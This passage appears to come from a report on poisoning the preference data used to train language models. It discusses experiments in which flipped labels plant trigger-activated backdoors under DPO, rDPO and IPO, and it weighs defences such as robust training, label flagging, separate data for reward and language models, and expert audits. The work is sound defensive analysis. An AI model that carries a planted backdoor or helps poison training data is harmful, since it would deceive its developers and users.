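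The experimental results fit this explanation. Fu and colleagues compared training methods on a 7-billion-parameter model under attack. The average attack score was 30.0 with ordinary DPO and only slightly lower, 28.6, with rDPO. IPO, which is designed to fit the training labels less tightly, had the lowest score, 22.7. But most of the attack still worked, and the model trained with IPO also behaved less normally when the trigger was absent.

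Newer methods make weaker assumptions about which labels are false, but still require a rough estimate of how many are. The defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) take the number of flipped labels as an input, and they introduce some error even when every label is true. An audit can't supply the number of flipped labels precisely. By the earlier calculation, detecting lies on 1 percent of comparisons takes about 12,500 trusted checks when honest raters are wrong on 10 percent.

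Other methods flag suspicious labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) evaluates such methods by the share of false labels they catch and the share of true labels they flag. Suppose a method catches 80 percent of 1,000 false labels but also flags 5 percent of 99,000 true ones. Only 14 percent of the flagged labels would be false. The company could discard 5 percent of its good labels without much harm, but these would probably include many from careful people with unusual tastes. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their false comparisons were hard to detect because the replies looked so much like the originals.

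Two other measures don't require the company to identify the false labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues weakened their attack by training the reward model and the language model on separate data. The company can also have experts check more of the comparisons that would do the most damage if their labels were false. It can calculate which comparisons these are because, as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* shows, the size of a flip's effect on training depends on how the two replies differ, not on which one the rater chose.
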